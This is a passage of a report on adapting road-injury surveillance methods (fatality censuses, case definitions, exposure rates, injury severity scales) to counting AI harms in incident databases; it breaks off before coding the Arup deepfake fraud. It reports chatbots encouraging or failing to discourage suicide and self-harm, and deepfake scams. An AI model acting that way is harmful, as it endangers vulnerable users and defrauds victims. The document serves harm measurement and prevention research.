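# Population surveillance of AI harms using the methods of injury epidemiology

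## How road injuries are counted, and how AI harms are counted today

Injury epidemiology is the branch of public health that studies how often people get hurt, who they are and what they were doing at the time, in order to prevent injuries. Road traffic is one of its best-developed subjects. The United States has kept a record of every fatal crash on its public roads since 1975, and legislators, engineers and safety researchers have used it to judge speed limits, helmet laws and airbags. Artificial intelligence now harms people too. Families have sued over suicides in which they say a chatbot played a part, and criminals use cloned voices and faked video to steal money. Nobody keeps a comparable record of these harms. A few databases, built mainly from news stories, give a number of events but no measure of how much people were using the systems involved. Whether the methods used for road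 injuries would also work for AI depends a good deal on how road injuries are counted, so this section begins there.

### Surveillance, and how it differs from investigation

Public health surveillance is the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health data", with a link to prevention. *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*, a review by Hall, Correa and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), kept this existing definition and split the work into six steps, from designing the system to applying the results in public health programmes. Because the link to prevention is essential, an archive that nobody uses for prevention would not qualify. Surveillance also covers injury. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a World Bank handbook, gives a 1988 wording by Stephen Thacker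 and Ruth Berkelman under which the data go to the people responsible for controlling "disease and injury". For AI, surveillance would mean the continuous, systematic collection and analysis of data on harm in a defined population, used to guide prevention.

An accident investigator studies the wreck and the injuries in great detail to learn why one particular crash happened. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has teams that do this and publishes a long coding manual for them (NHTSA, 2025). Surveillance leaves out most of that detail so that thousands of cases can be compared. The comparison can reveal patterns that no single investigation could, such as the difference in seat belt use between people who die in crashes and people who survive them. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that 48% of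 the passenger vehicle occupants who died that year, and whose belt use is known, were unrestrained, compared with 13% of occupants who survived fatal crashes.

The number of cases counted in a period is the numerator. On its own it is hard to interpret, because it depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong. The amount of opportunity for harm in the same period is the exposure, or denominator: miles driven, say, or conversations held with a chatbot. Dividing one by the other gives the rate:

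rate = cases ÷ exposure

American agencies usually report road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. They calculate this rate using one data system that counts deaths and another that estimates miles. A third system estimates injuries and less serious crashes.

### Deaths, injuries and miles

The death counts come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of all qualifying crashes. To qualify, a crash must involve a motor vehicle on a road open to the public, and someone, inside or outside a vehicle, must die of it within 30 days. NHTSA funds an agency in each state, where trained employees called FARS analysts assemble the records using only existing documents. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* page lists police crash reports, vehicle registrations, driver records, road classifications, death certificates, toxicology reports and ambulance records. The analysts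 code more than 170 data elements about the crash, the vehicles and the people, including the time of day, the light, the location, the drivers' blood alcohol and the occupants' use of seat belts.

Software then checks each entry. If an analyst enters "11 a.m." as the time and "dusk" as the light, the system rejects both codes, according to NHTSA's brochure *Fatality Analysis Reporting System* (2014). Still, belt use was unknown for 11% of the vehicle occupants who died in 2024, and NHTSA estimates the alcohol result statistically when there is no test. The death count also changes slightly as late documents arrive. For 2023, it rose from 40,901 in the first annual file to 41,025 in the final one.

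FARS combines forms that police officers, coroners and registry clerks have already filled in for their own purposes. A person who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam may leave a bank record and perhaps a police report, but there is no reason to expect either to have a field for AI involvement.

Only about 36,000 of an estimated 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 2024 were fatal. For the rest, NHTSA relies on a second system, the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS). Coding six million reports would be very expensive, so CRSS staff draw a random sample from hundreds of police agencies in 60 areas, which NHTSA chose to reflect the country's geography, population, driving and crashes. Trained coders enter about 120 data elements for each selected crash. According to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System* page, they use only the police report, so the data lack anything the officer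 left out. The system also misses crashes that drivers settle between themselves without a police report.

Sampling also introduces a margin of error. Using CRSS data, NHTSA estimates that 2.42 million people were injured in 2024, down from 2.44 million in 2023, and reports that the decrease was not statistically significant. It does not run this test on deaths because it counts them in a census, which has no sampling error.

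The mileage figures come from a different agency, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which collects hourly counts from about 5,000 permanent traffic counters. According to FHWA's *Traffic Volume Trends*, staff calculate how much traffic has changed since the same month of the previous year, then apply that percentage to the previous year's mileage. A fuller annual figure is based on state data, with average daily traffic on each section of road multiplied by the section's length. Many of those traffic averages are fairly out of date. FHWA's *Discussion of Travel Growth*, from the 2005 edition of its statistics, says that most states counted traffic only periodically, such as once every three years.

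So the denominator is a good deal rougher than the numerator. This turns out not to matter much for long-run trends, where an error of a few percent disappears beside the size of the change. Having no denominator matters a lot more. NHTSA requires companies that operate self-driving vehicles to report their crashes but not their mileage. As Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, point out, nobody can compute a crash rate from those reports alone. (The researchers work for Waymo, a self-driving company that does publish its miles.)

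### What a rate shows that a count hides

In 1975, the first year of FARS, 44,525 people died on American roads, according to *Trends Table 6. All Motor Vehicle Fatal Crash Statistics, 1975-2019* from FMCSA, the federal truck-safety regulator. In 2024, 39,254 people died, 12% fewer. The death count alone understates the progress made with seat belts, airbags and drink-driving laws, because Americans drove 1.33 trillion miles in 1975 and 3.29 trillion in 2024. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by about 64%, from 3.35 to 1.19. At the 1975 rate, the driving done in 2024 would have killed roughly 110,000 people.

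Other pairs of years illustrate the same point differently. The 2019 and 2020 figures below come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table covering 1900 to 2024.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 44,525 | 1,328 | 3.35 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 1,527 | 3.35 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 3,262 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 2,904 | 1.34 |
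| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

Road deaths rose by 15% between 1975 and 1980, but the rate per mile did not change because people also drove 15% more. The count alone would have wrongly suggested that driving was getting more dangerous. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, deaths rose by 7% while people drove far fewer miles, so deaths per mile rose by about a fifth and the count understated the increase in danger. The number of deaths was nearly the same in 2020 and 2024, but the rates were quite different.

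Even the starting figure depends on which deaths are counted. FHWA's table lists 45,500 deaths for 1975, nearly a thousand more than FARS, and a rate of 3.43. FHWA applied the 30-day limit only from 1976, which probably explains the difference.

A single national rate can also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. People outside a car, truck or bus (motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists) made up 20% of road deaths in 1996, or roughly 8,400, and 38% in 2024, or roughly 14,800. Their deaths rose much faster than the amount of driving, so the long decline in the national rate came mostly from people inside vehicles. Researchers can see this only because each record has a field for where the victim was. A single number for AI safety could likewise hide a group for whom harms are increasing.

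NHTSA estimates that road deaths continued to fall in the first half of 2026, to 16,750, down 2.5% from 17,175 a year earlier, while miles driven rose by 0.8%. The rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven, which NHTSA's *First Half 2026 Traffic Deaths Hit Near-Record Low* describes as the second-lowest for any half-year in US history. These early estimates will change, but probably not by much, since the early rate for 2024 was 1.20 and NHTSA now reports 1.19.

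### How accidents became a subject for epidemiology

For a long time most people blamed road deaths on bad luck or bad driving, and tried to prevent them by telling drivers to be careful. In 1949 John Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that injuries follow patterns of person, place and season just as diseases do, and that researchers could study them using the same three categories: the host who is injured, the agent that does the damage, and the environment. The psychologist James Gibson, and later the physician William Haddon, argued that the agent is energy, reaching the body in amounts that human tissue cannot withstand. On this view a car carries the agent of injury much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite.

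If energy does the damage, then spreading the force out or keeping it away from the body can prevent an injury even when the crash still happens. Haddon had trained in epidemiology and run a driver research centre for New York State. In 1966 he became the first head of the federal agency that grew into NHTSA, which put him in a position to act on this idea, and he set up the first federal safety standards for vehicles. He also devised the Haddon matrix, a table that sorts countermeasures by whether they work before, during or after the event.

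Injury epidemiology took its vocabulary from infectious disease but counts cases differently. Influenza spreads from person to person, so the people who track it watch how fast cases are growing and need reports within days. Injuries are not contagious, and the number of crashes depends on how much people drive and how dangerous each mile is. The rate per unit of exposure therefore matters a great deal in injury work, and FARS is useful even though its final file appears long after the crashes. Hall and colleagues observe that a single system with compulsory reporting can sometimes cover infectious diseases, whereas surveillance of noninfectious conditions often has to combine indicators from many places.

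Some recent proposals for monitoring AI harms draw on the study of infectious disease. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems to pathogens because both reach populations of unknown size and reporting is patchy for both. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) place each type of AI harm in one of six phases modelled on the life cycle of an infectious hazard, including "rapid expansion" and "endemic". They had in mind the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on case counts known to be incomplete.

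The comparison with epidemics fits fraud to some extent, since criminals copy methods that work, and one success can lead to many more. It seems weaker for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or an automated system that wrongly denies a claim, because the victim does not pass the harm on. If cases rise, the first explanations to check are the same as for road injuries, either more use or more harm per use. In practice both groups of researchers accept this, because they use the vocabulary of epidemics but try to divide harm by exposure. Abraham and colleagues use miles driven for self-driving cars. For deepfakes they had to rely on the popularity of open-source deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is only a distant proxy for the number of deepfakes.

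### What a count of AI incidents mixes together

Counts of AI harms come mostly from AI incident databases, whose editors or software gather news reports about harm involving AI. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues warn that a raw count from such a database depends on how often each use of a system causes harm, how much people use it, and how likely a harmful event is to be noticed and reported. The count is roughly the product of all three. If use of a chatbot doubles and journalists become 50% more likely to report each case, the count triples, even if each conversation is no more dangerous than before. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and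 twelve for 2025. The count alone cannot show whether chatbots became more dangerous, because many more people were also using them and, after the first lawsuits, reporters knew what to look for.

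## Deciding what counts as one case of AI harm

Even the figure of twelve is less reliable than it looks, because an entry in the database can represent one death, a warning about a whole product, or a company's statement about thousands of its users. Road-safety agencies avoid this problem with a case definition, a written rule for whether an event counts and as how many cases. It must specify which harm counts, what part the technology must have played, where the event must have happened, how soon the harm must follow, and what the unit is, such as a crash or a person. If any of these is left open, two careful people can reach different totals from the same events.

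### The rule for road deaths

The FARS rule (a motor vehicle, a public road, a death within 30 days) settles many doubtful cases. It includes a death in a car that runs off a public road into a lake, even if the car hits nothing on the way, but excludes the death of a child hit by a car in a private driveway. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists a separate collection, Non-Traffic Surveillance, alongside FARS for events off public roads.

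FARS also keeps separate records for each crash, vehicle and person, and links them with shared case numbers, according to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025). A collision that kills three people is one fatal crash and three deaths, and an analyst can count either without going back to the police report. The 2024 counts of about 36,000 fatal crashes and 39,254 deaths are therefore consistent.

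The 30-day limit is arbitrary. Someone who dies on day 31 is just as much a victim of the crash, and NHTSA could have picked 20 days or 60. But every state applies the same limit every year, so it does little damage to comparisons. Suppose it misses 3% of deaths each year, and call the true number of deaths D₁ in the first year and D₂ in the second. The error then cancels:

recorded change = (0.97 × D₂) ÷ (0.97 × D₁) = D₂ ÷ D₁

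Under a vaguer rule, such as "died as a result of the crash", one state might include a death after six months while its neighbour might not, and the share of missed deaths would drift in ways that nobody could correct for. A fixed rule can also mislead if the share it misses changes. If hospitals learned to keep badly injured people alive for five weeks instead of three, recorded deaths would fall without anyone being saved, but an analyst would at least know where to look for that error. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they compare AI harms in two years, and they attach the same condition, that the method of measurement stays fixed.

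### What the AI definitions let in

Wei and Heim (2025) wrote in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Two of the best-known definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a monitor of AI news, and the AI Incident Database.

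The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms.

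The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, turn this into five questions for editors. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if not the exact model? Did the system help produce the event? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts? For the third question, they suggest a but-for test, in which editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

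The two definitions overlap a good deal, but they classify near misses differently. Suppose a caller with a cloned voice persuades someone to transfer their savings, and a bank employee stops the payment. Atherton and McGregor treat this as a near harm, so it goes into the AI Incident Database as an incident. The OECD calls it a hazard because nobody lost anything. A security flaw that researchers find and nobody exploits would also fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, whereas the database classes it as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the database's definition of an incident "eventy", meaning that something must have happened.

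The OECD's split seems better for counting harm, because readers can't tell from a combined total how many cases were deaths and how many were near misses. Near misses are still worth recording in a separate column.

The OECD's definition is also stricter about evidence, because it requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database accepts allegations. The difference is smaller in practice, because language models sort news stories for the OECD's monitor and the OECD states that it does not verify what the stories report.

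Other collections draw the line somewhere else again. AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, defines an incident partly by its becoming public, so a harm that stays secret is not an incident at all. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at a handful of its entries. One concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, which in their view does not meet the OECD's definition. Another concerned Adobe training an image generator on a competitor's images, which may or may not qualify depending on the definition. (They used an earlier OECD wording. The current one mentions intellectual property, so the Adobe case would have a better chance now if the training broke the law.)

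Neither main definition sets a time limit like the 30 days or fixes the unit to be counted. A "series of events" can last a weekend or a decade. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a rule set that grows over time. The second version of the guide, from October 2026, makes explicit that a disinformation campaign and a single episode within it may each have an entry. It also lets editors depart from the rules where applying them strictly would make a record less accurate. This flexibility is sensible for an archive whose main purpose is to stop developers repeating old failures, but it makes the entries a poor basis for measuring trends, because what counts as one entry in 2027 may differ from what counted in 2023.

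### Writing the definition as a question

Mengesha and colleagues write a separate question for each AI harm rather than one definition for all of them. Their format, SORT, is named after its four parts: Subject (who or what is at risk), Opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), Risk event (the harm to be counted) and Timeframe. The template is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They adapted the format from medicine, where researchers frame a clinical question by naming the patient, treatment, comparison and outcome.

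Their main example, slightly reworded, is this question: Among conversations between people in the United States and AI chatbots (Subject) in which the person seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Opportunity), in how many per calendar year (Timeframe) does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them (Risk event)? The table shows it next to the FARS rule.

| What the rule must settle | FARS | The chatbot question |
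|---|---|---|
| Harm | A death | A reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Part played by the technology | A motor vehicle was in the crash | A chatbot wrote the reply |
| Place | Public roads in the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico | Users in the United States |
| Time between event and harm | Up to 30 days | Not specified |
| Unit | Crash, vehicle or person | Conversation |

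The question is far more precise than either general definition, but its answer is a number of conversations, not of injured people. Someone who has forty such conversations can contribute forty cases, and a conversation counts the same whether the person dies the next day or feels better. Many of these cases would be hazards under the OECD's definition. The calendar year in the question only sets the period for counting cases, so a question about deaths would also need a limit on how long after a conversation a death could count.

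A question can also be too narrow. If the Subject is teenagers and the Risk event is a death by suicide that a chatbot assisted, a search will find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need broadening.

People can disagree about whether an entry matches even a carefully written question. In one study, people independently judged a sample of entries, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of people averaged 0.68 on a question about chatbots and 0.56 on one about injuries from self-driving cars. A language model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.81 and 0.69. These figures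 are rough because each question had only three or four human raters, but they suggest that anyone counting AI harms should test the definition on several coders before trusting the totals.

### Four hard cases

A person might talk to a chatbot for months, more and more about suicide, and then die. If the unit is a person harmed, this is one case. It is also one entry in the AI Incident Database, where Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a later lawsuit to the existing entry. The OECD's monitor may count it more than once, because it gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles will probably become a separate event. Under the SORT question above, each conversation with a bad reply is a case, so there could be dozens before the death.

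The time limit is harder to set here than for road deaths, because a crash happens at a particular moment, while conversations with a chatbot can go on for months. One solution would be to count a suicide if the person had discussed it with a chatbot in the 30 days before death. That limit would be as arbitrary as the one in FARS, and could work for the same reason. The count would include people whom the chatbot had urged to call a helpline, so it would measure how often these conversations precede a suicide, not how often they contribute to one.

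Cases are harder to count when one deepfake reaches many people. Imagine a fake video in which a famous investor recommends a fraudulent scheme. Fifty thousand people watch it and forty send money. That makes forty cases, or forty-one if the definition includes damage to the investor's reputation. The fifty thousand viewings are exposure, because each was an opportunity for harm. The AI Incident Database would normally have one entry for all of this, since its editors avoid creating one for every post, transaction or target. If the video were a sexual deepfake, the person harmed would be the one it depicts, and there would be one case however many people watched, although the size of the audience would affect how bad the harm was.

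Biased screening software is the most awkward of these cases because the victims may never find out. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply for jobs, and the software passes 200 of the women and 300 of the men. About 100 women have lost an interview to the bias, but nobody can tell which of the 800 rejected women they are. Atherton and McGregor classify a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue, not an incident, so they would count zero incidents until somebody traced the decisions, and probably one after that. The OECD's wording covers the case from the start, since someone can violate a person's rights without that person knowing, but the OECD would also count only one incident, and only if a newspaper reported it. An epidemiologist would compare the two groups and count 100 excess rejections, which nobody could find by adding up individual reports.

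Something similar happened on a national scale in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show how difficult the editors' work can be. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and each family could arguably be treated as a separate incident. The database records the case as a single entry, Incident 101.

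The fourth case is a car with driver assistance that hits a stopped lorry and injures two people, with a human at the wheel. This is one crash with two people injured. If one of them dies within 30 days, it is also one fatal crash in FARS, whether or not the assistance was on. To count it as an AI harm, someone has to decide whether the software was driving at the relevant moment. For automated driving systems, NHTSA's reporting order requires that the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The same limit would work for driver assistance. It would include a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last second and switched the system off, and the coder would not have to decide whether the driver or the software was to blame.

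Crash records can still miscount cases. Two companies may each report the same crash to NHTSA, which makes one crash look like two. Several crashes can also appear as one case. Paeth and colleagues cite a single entry in the AI Incident Database about a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Separate, linked records for events and people, as in FARS, would work for the suicide, the deepfake and the car crash. They would not help much with the screening software, because its harm is visible only in a comparison.

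### Twelve entries, ten thousand harms

The database search for chatbots and self-harm is the clearest example of the problem with a loosely defined unit. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model read the entries, decide which ones matched their question, and estimate the lowest and highest number of harms each described. They then added up the ranges, which gave a total of two harms for the two entries from 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the twelve from 2025.

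When the researchers read the entries, they found that both 2024 entries concerned a single suicide. Of the twelve for 2025, six concerned individuals who had died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to give bad replies. The remaining three were composite reports about many people or many chatbots: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the Character.AI platform, a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. OpenAI's statement and the review of characters accounted for almost the whole total.

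Between 2024 and 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold, the number of entries about individuals rose threefold, and the number of "harms" rose at least five-thousandfold. The last figure is close to meaningless because it counts people who told a chatbot they were suicidal. Telling a chatbot this does not mean the chatbot harmed them, and if they belong in the calculation at all, they belong in the denominator.

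A similar search of the OECD's monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite reports, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four people harmed in those three. The raw matches rose nearly tenfold, but the remaining cases are far too few to establish a trend.

The range was even wider for fraud. The 21 entries for 2025 about deepfake investment scams represented anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims, a difference of about 42,000 times. No statistical technique can correct a count like that afterwards. The people who build the record have to choose a unit before they start counting and keep composite reports in a separate file, where they can still provide background or clues about exposure.

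### Involvement or cause

FARS requires only involvement, so the analyst does not have to decide who was at fault, or whether a different driver or a better car would have avoided the crash. NHTSA records that sort of information in other files, which do not affect whether the crash counts. They include one for vehicle circumstances that "may have contributed to the crash" and others for distraction, impairment and the offences police charged drivers with.

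Most definitions of AI harm require a judgment about causation before a case can be counted. The OECD requires that the system "leads to" the harm, and the AI Incident Database uses its but-for test, although Atherton and McGregor stress that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible. Causation is hard for coders to judge because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, and the answer may be unattainable even with full access to the system.

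There is a good argument for following road-crash surveillance and recording only whether AI was involved, not whether it caused the harm. A coder with access to a chat log can check whether someone discussed suicide with a chatbot the week before they died, but not whether the person would otherwise have lived. Companies will also dispute causation for as long as a lawsuit lasts, so a count of proven cases would depend partly on how quickly courts reach decisions. Researchers can still study causation if the count leaves it out. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) doesn't record whether someone died because they weren't wearing a seat belt, but researchers can use its records of who wore one to investigate the effect of belts.

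The main objection to counting cases by AI involvement is that involvement becomes uninformative once everybody uses AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. Suppose chatbots had no effect on suicide and suicidal people used them about as much as everyone else. Roughly a third of the people who died by suicide would still have used one for health questions, and the number of "AI-involved" suicides would have doubled in a year.

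They ran into this problem with cyberattacks on large financial firms. They defined an AI-enabled attack as one in which the attacker made any use of AI, and concluded that practically every sophisticated attack now qualifies, so the label no longer separates one attack from another. The number of investment frauds that count as AI-enabled can also depend heavily on the test. Of about 73,000 investment fraud complaints to the FBI in 2025, about 6% mentioned AI, but about 85% involved a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media.

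The objection is serious, but it applies to roads as well. Every case in FARS involves a motor vehicle, and FARS is still useful because each record is detailed and can be combined with an estimate of miles driven. An equivalent for AI would record what the AI system did, such as cloning a voice, rejecting an application or answering a question about suicide, and compare the resulting rates of harm with those among similar people who did not use it.

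The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has built part of this into a coding scheme for the AI Incident Database. One field records whether an AI system was involved, and another records whether its behaviour can be "directly and clearly linked" to the harm, with "maybe" as a permitted answer. An analyst can count cases broadly using the involvement field alone, or narrowly using both.

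Recording AI involvement would work best where a log survives, as it often does with chatbots and cars. It would work less well for fraud. The victim of an investment scam usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages, so the involvement field would often stay blank.

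## Grading how severe a harm is

A case definition determines which events count, but the total counts a cracked bumper the same as a death. Minor events also far outnumber serious ones, so the total can rise while deaths fall. In the United States, a 1% rise in police-reported crashes in a year would add 62,000 crashes, more than all the fatal ones.

People also report minor events less consistently. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes that damage only property are not reported to the police. Suppose insurers began requiring a police report with every claim, and the share reported rose from 40% to 44%. Recorded property-damage crashes would rise by 10% even if the actual number stayed the same. Recorded deaths would barely change, because nearly every road death is already recorded.

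AI harms probably follow the same pattern. If a chatbot company added a button for reporting bad answers, it would collect many more complaints about small errors but few additional reports of deaths. Without severity grades, an analyst would see only a jump in the total. People who work on AI risk seem to want such grades. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 of them, 41 rated the need for better methods of estimating severity at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

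### Police grades and medical grades

American police officers grade everyone in a crash on a scale called KABCO, after its five grades. K means killed; A, a suspected serious injury, such as a broken limb or unconsciousness at the scene; B, a suspected minor injury, such as bruises or small cuts; C, a possible injury, such as pain without a visible wound; and O, no apparent injury. The grade costs almost nothing to collect and exists for nearly every reported crash. But the officer has little medical training and often only a few minutes, and so may overrate a scalp cut that bleeds heavily or miss a torn spleen that shows no outward sign.

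The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) uses medical records to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). Doctors and engineers first published it in 1971, and the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine now maintains it. A trained coder looks up each injury in a dictionary that lists its grade. The grade mostly reflects the threat to life, so whiplash gets a 1 even if the pain lasts for years.

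An injured person often has several AIS grades, and researchers need some way to summarise them. The simplest is to take the highest, the maximum AIS or MAIS. This ignores everything except the worst injury, although someone with three serious injuries is more likely to die than someone with one. Susan Baker, Brian O'Neill, William Haddon and William Long looked at this in 1974, using the records of 2,128 people hurt in crashes. They found that the death rate rose much faster than the AIS grade, and that injuries to a second and third part of the body made death more likely. Their Injury Severity Score (ISS) therefore squares the grades before adding them:

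ISS = a² + b² + c²

Here a, b and c are the highest AIS grades in the three worst-injured regions of the body, out of six: head and neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs and pelvis, and skin. A driver might have a badly torn spleen (AIS 4), a broken thigh bone (3), a broken shin (2), a concussion (2) and a bruised arm (1). The MAIS is 4. For the ISS, the coder uses the grades for the spleen (abdomen), thigh (limbs) and concussion (head). The coder leaves out the shin because the thigh is a worse injury in the same region, and the bruise because skin is the fourth-worst region.

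ISS = 4² + 3² + 2² = 16 + 9 + 4 = 29

Hospitals often treat a score above 15 as major trauma. The maximum is 75, and any patient with an injury graded 6 gets it automatically. Nobody can score 7 or 15, because no three squares add up to either. A person with one critical injury and two trivial ones scores 27 (25 + 1 + 1), and so does a person with three serious injuries (9 + 9 + 9), although their chances of survival differ. Adding up severity therefore loses information even within one kind of harm and with good medical records.

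### How often the two disagree

Researchers can check police grades against medical information where they have it. In *Reliability of Police-Reported Information for Determining Crash and Injury Severity* (2003), Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 49% of the drivers police had put in the A group had no more than minor injuries. NHTSA's 2011 conversion table, which the US Department of Transportation has used in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, implies a figure of 59% for everyone in the A group, including people who weren't driving.

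| Police grade | MAIS 0–1 (none or minor) | MAIS 2 (moderate) | MAIS 3–5 (serious or worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, suspected serious injury | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| B, suspected minor injury | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| C, possible injury | 92% | 6% | 1% |
| O, no apparent injury | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Police get the order right, since an injury graded A is about five times as likely as one graded B to turn out serious. But the A group is a poor count of serious injuries, because most people in it are not seriously hurt and many people who are seriously hurt are in the much larger B group. Both comparisons date from when A stood for an "incapacitating" injury, which states defined in different ways. Federal rules have required a common definition since 2019. The grades may well be more accurate now, although the change makes it harder to compare serious injuries before and after.

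Medical coding is expensive, so NHTSA assigns AIS grades only to the few thousand crashes a year that its investigators study in detail. It relies on KABCO for the rest.

A coder who grades an AI harm from a news story is in a worse position than the police officer. They have only the journalist's account, and the journalist may never have met the victim.

### What the AI scales grade

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts harms mainly by kind. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides them into tangible harms, such as injury, financial loss and property damage, and intangible harms, such as invasion of privacy, unequal treatment, psychological harm and rights violations. It separates the two because people mostly agree on whether a tangible harm has happened, whereas ideas of privacy and fairness vary a lot from place to place.

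Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work. Paeth et al. report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Annotators often found it hard to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred or only could have.

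CSET's scheme has fields for the number of people killed and injured, but doesn't grade injuries. Under the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, a lost limb and a scraped elbow both count as injuries. CSET left severity for a later version. Its older taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database still displays, used a single scale for all kinds of harm, from "negligible" to "critical". "Severe" could mean that a small number of people died or almost died, or that civil liberties were significantly disrupted across a region. Annotators graded 12 incidents as moderate and 6 as severe, and marked 16 as unclear or unknown.

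The AI Incident Tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most developed attempt so far to grade AI harms. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it rates every entry in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories, each on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET, and the MIT team added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true).

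A language model does the rating. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original two-stage procedure. The model first read all the reports about an incident, summarised them and listed the harms in each category. It then graded those harms in a separate request, seeing only the structured list because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong grades. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so people could trace mistakes.

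Using a model to grade harms makes it easy to change the scale. According to *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), the developers replaced a scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5, rewrote the definitions to remove ambiguities, and had the tool classify the whole dataset again. Road-safety agencies can't do that, so when a state changes its definition of an A injury, nobody regrades people who were hurt ten years earlier.

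The tracker's developers acknowledge that its scale covers single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. They also acknowledge that the reports are voluntary and vary in quality. Level 1, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so readers can't distinguish a small financial loss from none. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed June 2026 data in which 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were at level 1 for direct financial harm.

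### Coding a $25.6 million fraud

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions a $25.6 million scam against the engineering company Arup as one of the high-profile harms involving general-purpose AI. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and then transferred the money to the fraudsters.

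MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, has published criteria for all five levels in the ten original categories. It wrote them out for a survey of experts, and the tracker's current wording may differ. Two careful coders could apply them to the fraud like this:

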